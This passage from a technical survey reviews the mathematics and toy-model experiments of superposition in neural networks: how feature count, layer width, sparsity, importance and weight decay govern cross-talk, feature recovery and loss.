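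The number of candidate items matters much less. With 1,000 dimensions and 10 stored items, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a threshold of 1/2 is five standard deviations from zero. An absent item has about a 3 in 10 million chance of passing it. The expected number of false matches is about 0.003 with 10,000 candidates and 0.3 with a million. Reducing it to 0.003 with a million candidates takes only about 36% more width, even though the ratio of candidates to dimensions rises from 10 to more than 700.

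### Random directions reach the floor too

For a common kind of readout, cross-talk close to the floor, the least possible amount, doesn't show that training has arranged a layer's directions well. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows why.

This readout is calibrated, meaning it reads each feature at its correct strength. For feature i it uses a vector gᵢ with gᵢ · wᵢ = 1, chosen to minimize the sum of the squared cross-talk coefficients (gᵢ · wⱼ)². The minimum is 1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ is the alternative capacity of Scherlis and colleagues from the previous section.

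Borobia and colleagues call hᵢ the feature's leverage. Since the leverages add up to m, the average cross-talk is lowest when every feature has leverage m/d, and it equals the floor in that case. The distance from the floor therefore measures only how unevenly the features divide the available dimensions.

For example, a layer with 100 dimensions might spread 500 features evenly over 25 of them and another 500 over the remaining 75. The leverages are 0.05 in the first group and 0.15 in the second. The mean squared cross-talk coefficient is 37% above the floor, although the layer still has ten features per dimension.

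Random directions divide the dimensions almost evenly without any training. Borobia and colleagues generated seven random codes with between 4.5 and 85.3 features per dimension. Under the calibrated readout, the codes' cross-talk was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the floor. But reading each random feature with its own direction gives a mean squared overlap of about 1/m, which is nearly twice the floor at two features per dimension and 11% above it at ten.

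A code can meet the lower bound exactly and still be useless, as with the two clusters of identical directions in the previous section. Borobia and colleagues build larger examples by stacking several copies of one orthonormal basis, so several features share each direction and no readout can tell them apart.

A fair benchmark for a trained code is thus a random code of the same shape. The paper applies this test to 40 published weight matrices: 24 sparse autoencoder decoders and 16 projections from ordinary network layers. Their cross-talk was between 1.0055 and 1.2018 times the floor. All 40 had more cross-talk than random directions, although those at the low end would look almost optimal if compared only with the floor.

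### Tied and free linear readouts

A tied readout estimates each feature by taking the inner product of the activations with that feature's own direction. A free readout can use any other direction and any scale. Shi and colleagues compare the two for uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance σ². The average squared error per feature is at least

σ²(d/m − 1) for a tied readout and σ²(1 − m/d) for a free one.

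With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the minimum error is 9σ² for the tied readout and 0.9σ² for the best free readout. Always answering zero gives an error of σ², so here the tied readout is worse than ignoring the activations. Evenly spread directions reach both minimums, and for them the best free readout is the tied readout multiplied by m/d. In this example, that shrinks everything to a tenth, which removes almost all of the cross-talk but also most of the signal, leaving an error slightly below σ².

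In both cases the error depends only on the ratio. This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems, because the errors are relative to the variance of a feature, and a rare feature has very little variance. Suppose a layer has 10,000 dimensions and a million evenly spread features, of which five random ones are active on each input with a strength of 1 or −1. The cross-talk in a tied readout has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so thresholds at 1/2 and −1/2 will almost always recover a feature's value correctly. Yet the cross-talk has 99 times the variance of the feature, which gives the readout an R² of −98. Even the best linear readout has an average R² of only 0.01.

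Interference in such a layer is negligible if the next layer has to detect which features are active, but the same layer appears to have lost almost everything if a researcher scores linear readouts by explained variance.

### Widths needed to recover features

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how wide a layer must be for a linear readout to estimate every feature to within ε of its true value whenever at most k features are active, each with a strength between −1 and 1. They allow any linear encoding and any linear readout. For d features and a fixed ε, a width of order k² log d is enough.

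The proof uses random directions with entries of ±1/√m, where m is the layer's width. The overlap between any two exceeds a given size μ with probability at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). A width of about 4 ln(d)/μ² is therefore enough for some arrangement of d directions in which no pair's overlap exceeds μ. The cross-talk from k active features is then at most kμ, so setting μ = ε/k keeps the error within ε.

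For a million features, ten of them active, and an error below 1/2, this argument requires about 22,000 dimensions. The required width doubles when the number of features is squared to a trillion, and quadruples when the number of active features doubles.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no linear scheme can do much better. Apart from a factor of log k, the width must grow as k² log(d/k), as long as d is large enough compared with k³/ε². The argument has three steps:

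1. A matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If the layer is too narrow, every large enough group of features therefore contains a pair with a cross-talk coefficient above ε/k in magnitude.
2. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that some feature has such a coefficient with at least 2k others.
3. At least k of these coefficients have the same sign. When those k features are active together, their cross-talk adds up to more than ε.

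The k² comes from this worst case, in which all the cross-talk has the same sign and adds up to about k/√m. On typical inputs, positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so the total is closer to √(k/m).

The theorem constrains the overlaps between readout directions and feature directions, but the feature directions can still overlap heavily with each other. Garg and colleagues construct such a code by adding one long common vector to every feature direction, which makes all the features nearly parallel. The readout directions are almost orthogonal to the common vector, so it adds very little to the readouts. The same order of width is still enough. A large measured overlap between features is therefore compatible with very little cross-talk, though not if all the feature and readout vectors must have a length near one.

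Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout does not substantially reduce this width if the goal is to tell which binary features are active on every sparse input. A ReLU keeps the order of the scores it receives, so it cannot separate cases that the linear score does not already separate. The example of two features in one dimension is consistent with this. If at most one feature is active, h already separates the cases, because it is above 1/2 only when the first feature is active. The ReLU improves the R² of the estimates by removing their errors on absent features.

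Much less width is enough if the readout only has to work on most inputs. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study binary features and a ReLU readout with a bias, and ask when the readout is positive for exactly the active features. If the active features are random and independent, the readout succeeds with high probability when the width m is large compared with k log d, where k is the expected number of active features. The result assumes evenly spread directions whose largest overlap is much smaller than 1/log d.

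When an adversary chooses the inputs, the limit falls to about √m active features. One of the paper's examples has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with every overlap equal to 1/7 or −1/7. With three active features, cross-talk can raise an inactive feature's score to at most 3/7 and lower an active feature's score to no less than 5/7, so a threshold between these values always works. With four, both bounds are 4/7, and no threshold works for every input. The guarantee covers at most three active features, although the paper also shows an input with six that the same kind of readout recovers correctly.

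Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that when all overlaps have the same magnitude, as in this code, the safe number of active features is about half the reciprocal of the overlap. That number is about √m/2 when d is much larger than m, and about 1.4 times as large when d/m is 2, so the ratio again matters mainly when it is small.

The other way to save width is to use a more powerful decoder. Basis pursuit searches all the feature vectors that could have produced the activations and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Results from compressed sensing, the study of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, guarantee that this method exactly recovers every input with at most k active features at a width of order k log(d/k). The guarantee requires every small group of feature directions to be nearly orthogonal as a group, a condition that suitable random directions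 satisfy. Basis pursuit also has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a single linear map with a ReLU cannot do.

| Readout | Which inputs | What it recovers | Width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | All with at most k active features | Values, with error below ε | k² log d |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU | All with at most k active binary features | Which features are active | k² log d |
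| Linear map, bias and ReLU | Random, with k active binary features on average | Which features are active, with high probability | k log d |
| Sparse optimisation | All with at most k active features | Exact values | k log(d/k) |

None of these widths is a fixed multiple of d. If k stays the same, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width before recovery fails, so the ratio d/m has no fixed critical value. Instead, m should be compared with k log d or k² log d, depending on the readout and the inputs.

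### Computing new features

So far, the layer has only had to preserve existing features. Networks also compute new features from old ones, which can require far more width. A simple test case is the logical AND of two binary features, which is 1 only if both are active.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider networks with layers of width m that must compute q outputs, each from a pair of input features, with both the inputs and the outputs in superposition. They prove by a counting argument that q can be at most of order m²/log m. By changing only its parameters, a single architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of q pairs, and specifying such a list takes about q log q bits. A network with a constant number of m × m weight matrices and a constant number of bits per weight has only about m² bits.

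If we ignore constants and use base-2 logarithms, a width of 10,000 allows about 7.5 million computed features, or 750 per neuron. Doubling the width allows nearly four times as many, so the maximum per neuron grows with width. A ratio of computed features to neurons that is impossible in a narrow network may therefore be possible in a wide one.

The limit depends on several assumptions:

- The depth and the precision of the weights are constant.
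- The outputs come in a specified order. Without that requirement, the proven limit is weaker.
- The network may make mistakes, but on fewer than half of a specified set of inputs with two active features.
- The same architecture must be able to handle every possible list of pairs. A network for one particular list may need far less width.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit, with a width of order √q log q, when at most two inputs are active. Part of the construction gives each output its own random set of neurons. Each of the output's two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the set when active, and a bias subtracts 1, so after a ReLU the neurons are positive only if both inputs are active. The next step averages over the set to reduce interference from overlapping sets. Inputs that contribute to many outputs need a different method, because their sets would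 overlap too much. For k active inputs, the required width grows by a factor of k2ᵏ log d, so the construction is practical only for very sparse inputs.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single layer that makes the AND of every pair of d features readable. If the input features are in superposition, the layer needs a width of order √d/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error. (The paper's abstract gives a larger width, of order d^(2/3).) For a fixed ε, a layer of width m can therefore make roughly m⁴ ANDs readable, far more than m²/log m. This does not contradict the limit, because the layer always computes the same function and needs no parameters to specify which pairs to use. A separate linear readout selects the pair, and the outputs do not have to fit back into m dimensions.

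In the construction, each neuron receives a small random subset of the inputs and a bias of −1, so it is on when at least two of its inputs are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair reads out their AND. A third active feature can turn on some of these neurons or strengthen their activation, but few of them are connected to it, so the average hardly changes. The guarantee covers every input with at most k active features, but it requires k to stay fixed while d grows.

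The result also reveals little about networks of realistic size. When the inputs are not in superposition, the required width is of order log⁸ d/ε². Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ d, to base 2, is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1 and a constant factor of 1, the layer would need 2.5 trillion neurons, whereas using one neuron for each pair of features would take only 0.5 trillion.

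Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes all these ANDs readable. So the fact that a probe can read an AND from a layer is no evidence that training put it there or that the network uses it.

In a deeper network, small readout errors can build up from layer to layer. After each computing layer, Hänni and colleagues add a correction layer that rounds the features back towards 0 or 1. According to Shi and colleagues, the corrected version lets a network of width m imitate a Boolean circuit with about m^(3/2) gates per layer, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of active features stays fixed. The network needs twice the circuit's depth and may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. The source gives only a sketch of the proof.

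### Exact thresholds for pairs of features

Most of these results leave out constant factors, which makes them hard to apply to a specific network. Li and colleagues find the constants for one case. Their layer stores d binary features along random directions, with k active features chosen at random, and a separate threshold unit for each pair of features detects whether both are active. The unit takes the inner product of h with wᵢ + wⱼ and fires if this score exceeds a bias. Without cross-talk, the score is 0, 1 or 2, so a natural bias is 3/2.

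When d is vastly larger than k, the required width depends as follows on the bias and on the definition of success:

| Requirement | Bias of 3/2 | Best bias |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero | 16k log d | 4k log d |
| All outputs are correct with probability approaching 1 | 8k log d | 2k log d |

Most of the risk of error comes from pairs with one active feature, which score about 1. At a bias of 3/2, cross-talk of 1/2 is enough to cause an error. There are far fewer pairs with two active features, so extreme cross-talk is rarer among them and they need less margin. Moving the bias from 3/2 towards 2 almost doubles the margin for pairs with one active feature and cuts the required width by a factor of four.

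The two definitions of success, average error count and the share of trials without errors, can give opposite results for the same layer because pairs share features. If one active feature happens to have an unusually high reading, it can spoil its pairs with a huge number of inactive features at once, so an event that may be very rare can still add a huge number of errors to the average. In one simulated case with k = 1,024 and d = k⁶⁴, all 4,096 random trials were free of errors, while the calculated expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

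Under the same conditions, the analysis also finds that with d = k⁴, recovering the individual features requires a width of 18k log k, while reading all their pairwise ANDs requires 50k log k with the best bias. As d grows further relative to k, the two requirements become equal to first order. Reading ANDs directly from the stored features can therefore require little or no extra width, provided that every pair has its own output unit. If the results have to go back into superposition for a later layer, that layer must handle many more active values, because k active features produce k(k − 1)/2 active ANDs, or 45 when k is 10.

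All of these thresholds are for random inputs. If an adversary can choose the active features after seeing the directions, Li and colleagues show that the required width rises to order k² log d, the same order that Garg and colleagues found for linear recovery.

The thresholds also apply only if the layer stores features as a weighted sum of directions. Li and colleagues show that a different code needs only 2k numbers for k active features, however many features there are in total. It numbers the features from 1 to d and stores the coefficients of a polynomial P(y), the product of (y − l)² over the active features l. P(i) is 0 if feature i is active and at least 1 if it is not, so P(i) + P(j) is below 1/2 only when both features are active. This sum is a linear function of the coefficients plus a constant, so an ordinary threshold unit can detect without error whether both features in any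 given pair are active. However, the code requires very high precision. With 1,000 features and ten active, it has only 20 coefficients, but the largest can exceed 10⁵⁹, and the unit still has to detect a difference of 1 in the sum.

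## Toy-model experiments that vary width and sparsity

Mathematics can show how much a layer of a given width could hold, but a trained network may hold less. To find out what training does, researchers train small networks on synthetic features, so they know d exactly, and vary the width and sparsity. Most of these experiments use the toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, or a close variant.

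### How the toy model works

The network compresses a list of features and then tries to reconstruct it:

1. Each input is a list of d feature strengths. Every feature is independently active with probability p, so an average of k = pd are active at once. An active feature has a random strength between 0 and 1, and an inactive one has strength 0.
2. A matrix W with m rows and d columns turns the list into m numbers, h = Wf. Column i of W is the direction of feature i.
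3. To read feature i back, the network takes the inner product of h with that same direction, adds a bias bᵢ and applies a ReLU.
4. The loss is the squared error on each feature, multiplied by the feature's importance Iᵢ and added up over all features. Training adjusts W and the biases to lower the average loss.

The ReLU in step 3 makes superposition worthwhile. Without it, the best network represents the m most important features along orthogonal directions and drops the rest, however sparse the inputs are. A ReLU network with 20 features and five dimensions does the same when every feature is always active. As the features get sparser, it starts to represent extra features along overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones.

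When features are very sparse, inputs with a single active feature account for most of the loss. On these inputs, negative cross-talk adds nothing to the loss because the ReLU turns it into zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive cross-talk, but it lowers the readout of active features. Longer feature directions partly offset this reduction.

### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

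Elhage and colleagues found that a feature can get its own dimension, share dimensions with other features, or go unrepresented. To see what determines the outcome, they trained networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1 and varied the importance I of the second, along with the sparsity of both.

There are three natural solutions, and their losses are easy to calculate if a dropped feature is always estimated at its average and the shared solution has no bias:

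| Solution | Directions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the second feature | 1, 0 | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Drop the first feature | 0, 1 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Share the dimension | 1, −1 | (1 + I)p²/6 |

As with features that are always 0 or 1, sharing is better when features are rare enough. p has to be below 4/7 if the features are equally important, and below 0.16 if one is ten times as important as the other.

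All three outcomes can occur at the same sparsity. At p = 0.3, the second feature goes unrepresented if its importance is below about 0.24, shares the dimension if its importance is between 0.24 and 4.2, and takes the whole dimension if its importance is above 4.2. The best solution changes abruptly where the losses of two solutions cross, and the trained networks showed similarly sharp boundaries. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change and found more such boundaries with three features in two dimensions. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* reports that the sharp boundaries disappear in toy mixtures of experts as the number of experts grows.

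The ratio d/m was 2 in all the two-feature networks, so it can't explain what happens to a given feature. Importance has the same effect in larger networks. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a network with 32 features and eight dimensions, in which each feature was active on 5% of inputs and was 10% less important than the one before. The trained network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22. The pressure was 4 features per dimension, but the packing was only 2.75 represented features per dimension.

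### Capacities that cluster at simple fractions

Elhage and colleagues next made all the features equally important and equally sparse. They trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity and calculated each feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. The capacities clustered at a few values, which correspond to simple geometric shapes:

| Shape formed by the directions | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Packing |
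|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2.5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 2.67 |

A square antiprism is a cube-like shape with one face twisted 45 degrees relative to the opposite face. Opposite pairs were especially common, and the average packing stayed near 2 over a wide range of sparsities.

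These shapes fit in so few dimensions because the networks divide their 30 dimensions into small orthogonal blocks, each with its own group of features. Features in different blocks do not overlap, so a feature can receive cross-talk only from the few others in its block. This division also explains why the networks had no cluster of features at a capacity of 3/5. Five points in three dimensions can form a triangular bipyramid, which has an average capacity of 3/5, but the bipyramid consists of a triangle and an opposite pair at right angles to it. The networks therefore had features at 2/3, from the triangle, and at 1/2, from the pair.

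The pressure, d/m, was 400/30, or about 13, at every level of sparsity. Only the way the features were packed changed, and with it how much they overlapped. For this kind of network, d/m is of little use in judging how crowded the layer is unless one also knows how often the features are active.

A related theorem suggests why the total number of features matters so little. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) analyze a version of the toy model that has no biases and whose readout raises each value to an odd power q instead of applying a ReLU. The features are equally important, and their strengths are symmetric around zero. They measure how much the best network reduces the loss compared with always outputting zero. The reduction is of order pm without superposition. With superposition, it is of order pm^q, as long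 as d is greater than m^q and p is at most about 1/m^q.

Neither expression includes the number of features. For q = 3 and ten dimensions, superposition makes the reduction about 100 times as large, up to constant factors, whether there are 2,000 features or two million. Adding features raises the total loss, but only because the network leaves more of them out or represents them poorly.

Unequal sparsity distorts the shapes that feature directions form. With five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the directions form a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues changed how often one of the five was active. The other directions moved away from it when it was active more often and closer to it when it was active less often. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. The number of represented features per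 dimension therefore fell from 2.5 to 2, although there were still five features and two dimensions.

### Where capacity goes

Scherlis and colleagues use a rule from economics to explain why a feature gets a full dimension, shares dimensions with other features, or gets none. The capacities of all the features can add up to at most m, so more capacity for one feature usually means less for another. A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss would fall if that feature had slightly more capacity. At the minimum loss, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still at least that high at capacity 1, and it gets none if its marginal benefit is no higher than that even at capacity 0.

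The rule assumes that extra capacity never increases the loss and that every possible allocation corresponds to some set of directions. Under these assumptions, sharing is stable only if each extra unit of capacity reduces the loss by less than the one before. If each extra unit instead reduces the loss by more, it is better to give some features a full dimension and the rest none.

To test the idea, Scherlis and colleagues analyze a network that computes rather than reconstructs. Its target is a weighted sum of squares, v₁f₁² + v₂f₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has m neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features. The features have mean zero and variance one, and κ is their kurtosis, here the average of the fourth power, which is large when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. Apart from a constant that the bias removes, the average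 loss is

(κ − 1) Σ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where nᵢ is the squared length of the direction wᵢ and the second sum is over pairs of different features, counted in both orders. The first term is the cost of giving features the wrong weight, and the second is the cost of interference. A higher kurtosis increases the first cost relative to the second, so it becomes worthwhile to represent more features and accept the interference.

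Sharing dimensions helps only if the features' kurtosis (κ) is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Below 3, every feature has either a full dimension or none. If a feature is active with probability p and its strength when active is uniform between −a and a, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, so sharing helps only when p is below 0.6. When κ is above 3, features share dimensions if their importances are similar enough, and the sparser they are, the more their importances can differ. Among the features that share, the most important can be up to (κ − 1)/2 times as important as the least important, which is 8.5 times at p = 0.1 and about 90 times at p = 0.01.

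The threshold doesn't depend on the number of features or neurons. The ratio d/m still affects how much interference there is, but not always in the expected direction. If all features have importance 1 and the kurtosis is above 3, each has capacity m/d and squared length

n = (κ − 1) / (κ − 3 + 2d/m)

and the interference cost per feature is 2n²(d/m − 1). This cost is zero when d/m is 1, rises to a peak when d/m is (κ + 1)/2, and then falls. At p = 0.1, where κ is 18, the peak is at 9.5 features per neuron, with an interference cost of 4.25 per feature. At 100 features per neuron, the interference cost is only about 1.2, because the network represents every feature so weakly. The total loss has still risen, from 8.5 to 15.7 per feature. A network can therefore have less interference under higher pressure and perform worse.

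This model weakens equally important features but doesn't drop any of them. Scherlis and colleagues also trained reconstruction networks like the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, with six features and three dimensions, and varied the importance of one feature. That feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2 across a wide range of sparsity and importance, whereas in their own model it changed gradually.

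### From partial to full representation

Guo and colleagues studied much larger toy models, again with equally important features. In the main experiment, an average of 50 of the 10,000 features were active (p = 0.005), with strengths between 0 and 2. They varied the width and estimated r with the participation ratio of the squared lengths.

In the narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with direction lengths around 1 and the other with lengths close to zero. All features were equally frequent and important, so nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As width increased, the first group grew until it included all 10,000 features. Guo and colleagues call the regimes before and after this point partial and full representation. They describe the change between them as a continuous phase transition, because r/d rises smoothly to 1 and then stays there.

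Networks of every width used superposition, with r greater than m. When features are independent and rare, using each dimension for only one feature is never the best solution, because adding another feature in the opposite direction to an existing one always lowers the loss.

To explain the transition, they use what they call the partial random-projection approximation. It makes three simplifications:

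- All r represented features have directions of the same length and the same bias, and the other features have directions of length zero.
- The mean squared overlap between represented features is as low as possible. When r is much larger than m, this is about 1/m, the same as for random directions.
- The cross-talk follows a normal distribution with mean zero.

One can then calculate the loss for any r and find the r that minimizes it. The outcome depends on a trade-off between two costs. For strengths between 0 and 2, dropping a feature costs about (4/3)p, the average of its squared strength over all inputs. The average cost of representing a feature is about

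(2/3) p² ln(1/p) × r/m

when features are rare and cross-talk is small. This cost comes mostly from the bias. Nearly all features are inactive on any given input, so the bias has to be low enough to remove cross-talk from almost every one of them. It has to be roughly √(2 ln(1/p)) standard deviations of the cross-talk below zero, or about 3.3 for p = 0.005. This bias also distorts the readouts of active features, and lengthening their directions can't fully correct the distortion because their strengths vary.

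Representing one more feature also adds cross-talk to all the others, so its total cost is twice the average cost. The best r is the one at which this total equals the cost of dropping a feature:

r = m / (p ln(1/p)), up to a maximum of d.

The network represents every feature once r reaches d. This happens at the critical width

m* = dp ln(1/p) = k ln(d/k).

For 10,000 features with 50 active, the critical width is about 265. This is only a rough estimate of where the transition happens, because cross-talk is not very small at that width. When comparing their models, Guo and colleagues treat networks at least 350 wide as fully representing the features.

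The experiments also varied the number of active features, and the measured transitions coincided when the widths were divided by k ln(d/k). The formula's constant multiplying k ln(d/k) is less reliable. The formula predicts that the critical width rises when strengths vary more, but in the experiments it fell. Minimizing the approximate loss numerically, without the formula's extra assumptions, gave the correct trend.

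Compressed sensing requires a width of the same order, as does the ReLU readout that Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyze for random inputs. The transition in trained networks therefore occurs at roughly the width where full representation becomes useful.

### A critical ratio for each firing probability

The formula for the critical width can be rewritten in terms of the ratio of features to dimensions. At the transition,

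d/m* = 1 / (p ln(1/p)).

The number of features has dropped out, so for a given firing probability there is a critical ratio. Below it the network represents every feature, and above it the network drops some. For 10,000 features, the formula gives:

| Active features, k | Firing probability, p | Critical width | Critical ratio, d/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 69 | 145 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 265 | 38 |
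| 100 | 1% | 461 | 22 |
| 200 | 2% | 782 | 13 |

A ratio of 30 would thus allow full representation with 50 active features but not with 100. If the number of active features stays fixed while the total grows, each feature becomes rarer and the critical ratio keeps rising. Judging whether a layer is overcrowded therefore requires the firing probability as well as the ratio.

The loss also follows a different law on each side of the transition. Well below the critical width, most of it comes from dropped features. The average loss per feature is close to (4/3)p, which is proportional to the number of active features and hardly depends on width. Well above the critical width, as long as m is still much smaller than d, the loss per feature is approximately

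(2/3) p² ln(1/p) × d/m.

In this regime, the ratio predicts interference well. For a fixed firing probability, the loss comes from cross-talk and is proportional to d/m, so doubling the width halves it. Doubling the number of active features from 50 to 100 at a fixed width multiplies the loss by about 3.5.

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) had already derived a similar law for large toy models in *The Persian Rug*. They assumed that the network treats all features alike, and found that the loss is of order p when m/d is much smaller than p, and of order p²d/m, up to logarithmic factors, when m/d is much larger than p. They also built weights by hand that spread the features evenly, and these matched the loss of trained networks. Replacing the ReLU with any other function applied to each readout separately could reduce the loss by at most a constant factor. But their assumption of equal treatment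 rules out partial representation, so it doesn't describe the narrow networks of Guo and colleagues.

The approximation also slightly overestimates the loss of wide networks. To study full representation, Guo and colleagues trained networks in which every direction had to have the same length. The overlaps reached the theoretical minimum, but the cross-talk was skewed towards negative values, which the ReLU removes. The loss was therefore a little lower than it would be for normally distributed cross-talk with the same variance. This effect disappears when the width is a tiny fraction of the number of features, but it shows that mean squared overlap does not fully determine the loss.

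### Higher packing with lower loss

The hypothesis becomes harder to apply below the critical width, where pressure and packing move in opposite directions. In the approximation, the cross-talk in the readout of a represented feature, relative to that feature's own strength, has a variance of about

(4/3) p (r/m − 1).

At a fixed firing probability, it depends only on the packing r/m. The pressure d/m matters only if it changes the packing.

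With 50 of 10,000 features active on average, the formula for r predicts that a network with a width of 50 represents only about 1,900 features. Dropping the others keeps the variance of the cross-talk at about 0.25, the same as at the critical width, although the pressure is more than five times as high. If the network represented all 10,000 features, the variance would be about 1.3, and the standard deviation would exceed the average strength of an active feature, which is 1.

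The formula predicts constant packing below the critical width. In the trained networks, packing instead peaked near the transition, because the formula is accurate only for extremely sparse features. As width increased, the measured quantities and the cross-talk implied by the approximation changed as follows:

| | Below the critical width | Above the critical width |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, d/m | Falls | Falls |
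| Packing, r/m | Rises to a peak near the transition | Falls |
| Cross-talk per represented feature | Rises with the packing | Falls |
| Dropped features | Fewer and fewer | None |
| Loss | Falls slowly | Falls roughly as 1/m |

A network near the transition is thus more densely packed than a narrower one but has a lower loss. Its denser packing correctly indicates more cross-talk, but the network reconstructs its inputs better because it leaves out fewer features. Above the transition, where r equals d, lower packing means lower loss.

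Pressure, by contrast, fell throughout, as the loss did, but it can't show whether the loss came from cross-talk or from missing features. To detect cross-talk, researchers have to look for errors in the features a network represents. A missing feature won't appear in any list of the features found in that network, so detecting it takes a different measurement.

Networks can limit cross-talk without dropping features. In the networks whose feature directions had to be equal in length, no feature could disappear on its own, so there was no transition. The loss still fell slowly at first and then faster, with a bend similar to that of the unrestricted networks, so the bend does not require some features to disappear while others remain.

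A network can also give each feature such a small share of its capacity that it appears to represent none. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports a network with 160 features, 20 dimensions and a firing probability of 1%. Its capacity score averaged about 0.08, so low that the paper's first classification counted every feature as unrepresented. But the squared lengths of the feature vectors averaged 1.40, so all 160 features were represented. The score also lacks a normalization, and adding it raises the average to about 0.11, close to the maximum possible average of 20/160, or 0.125. The network shared its dimensions almost evenly among all the features.

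### When some features are more frequent

The features in these experiments were equally frequent, which is unlikely in real data. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained networks in which the i-th most frequent feature fired with probability proportional to 1/i^ε, so a larger ε makes the frequencies more unequal. They kept the average number of active features fixed, so d, m and k were the same in networks with different values of ε.

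Making feature frequencies more unequal raised the critical width but lowered the loss. The critical width rose because the network adds features roughly in order of frequency, and the rarest ones contribute so little to the loss that they are worth representing only in a wider network. The loss fell because frequent features received a larger share of the dimensions, which reduced their cross-talk. Guo and colleagues predicted these changes with an approximation that assumes small differences in frequency. It predicted the directions correctly but overestimated the sizes. At ε = 0.2, the most frequent feature was already about five times as frequent as the average, which is too large a difference for the approximation.

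The transition occurs only when inequality is moderate, up to an ε of about 1. At ε = 2, the lengths of the directions decreased gradually from the most frequent features to the rarest, even in narrow networks. Represented and unrepresented features were no longer clearly divided, so r summarized many different lengths.

Unequal feature frequencies can also change how much a wider layer helps. For inputs with exactly one active feature, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) estimates that the loss falls as 1/m, where m is the layer's width, if most of the loss comes from well-represented features. If most of it comes from rare, poorly represented features, and the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α with α above 1, the estimate is 1/m^(2(α − 1)). At α = 1.25, doubling the width would reduce the loss by about 30% instead of 50%.

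## Experiments that keep the ratio fixed and change other conditions

In toy models, changing how often features are active can change interference even when the number of features d and the layer width m stay fixed, so the ratio of features to dimensions does not determine interference by itself. Researchers have also kept d and m fixed while changing the penalty on large weights, and have studied correlated features and the effect of random starting weights.

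### Weight decay

Weight decay is a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Liu, Liu and Gore, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used it to control how many features a toy model represents. Their model has the usual tied weights and ReLU readout. At each training step, an extra update changes the length of every feature direction wᵢ according to a setting γ (η is the learning rate):

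- If γ is positive, the update subtracts ηγwᵢ, which is ordinary weight decay.
- If γ is negative, the update adds η|γ|(1/|wᵢ| − 1)wᵢ, which moves the length of the direction towards 1.

The main sweep used six widths from 10 to 100 and 1,000 features, with an average of one active per input. The i-th most frequent feature was active with probability proportional to 1/i^α, and α ranged from 0 to 2. The lengths of the trained directions clustered near 0 and 1, so the researchers counted a feature as represented if its direction was longer than 1/2.

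The networks represented roughly m features when γ was positive and nearly all 1,000 when it was negative. At width 39, for example, the pressure d/m is about 26 in both cases, but the packing r/m rises from about 1 to about 26. Larger networks, with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, behaved the same way. Liu and colleagues call the two regimes weak and strong superposition.

| | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
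|---|---|---|
| γ in the larger networks | 0.1 | −1 |
| Represented features | About m | Nearly all d |
| Main source of loss | Missing features | Overlap |
| Loss as width grows | Depends on how frequencies fall off | Roughly 1/m unless frequencies are very unequal |

In the weak regime, the loss is close to 4/3 times the summed frequencies of the missing features, where 4/3 is the mean squared strength of an active feature. If α is above 1 and d is much larger than m, this sum falls as 1/m^(α − 1). In the strong regime, almost no features are missing, and the remaining loss comes from overlap. In the larger networks, the loss fell as m to the power −1.01, −1.0 and −0.89 for three different frequency distributions. At α = 1.5, doubling the width therefore cuts the loss by about 30% in the weak regime and by half in the strong one.

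At the same width, the networks with strong superposition had lower loss. Their features overlapped more, but their reconstruction was better because they represented features that the other networks left out.

Very unequal frequencies change how fast the loss falls in the strong regime. The trained networks' loss fell at close to the faster of the two rates given in the previous section, 1/m and 1/m^(2(α − 1)). Liu and colleagues observed this rule but did not derive it. Within each network, up to about m²/2 features had directions longer than 1, and their mean squared overlap was near the theoretical minimum. The other features overlapped more, and some were almost parallel.

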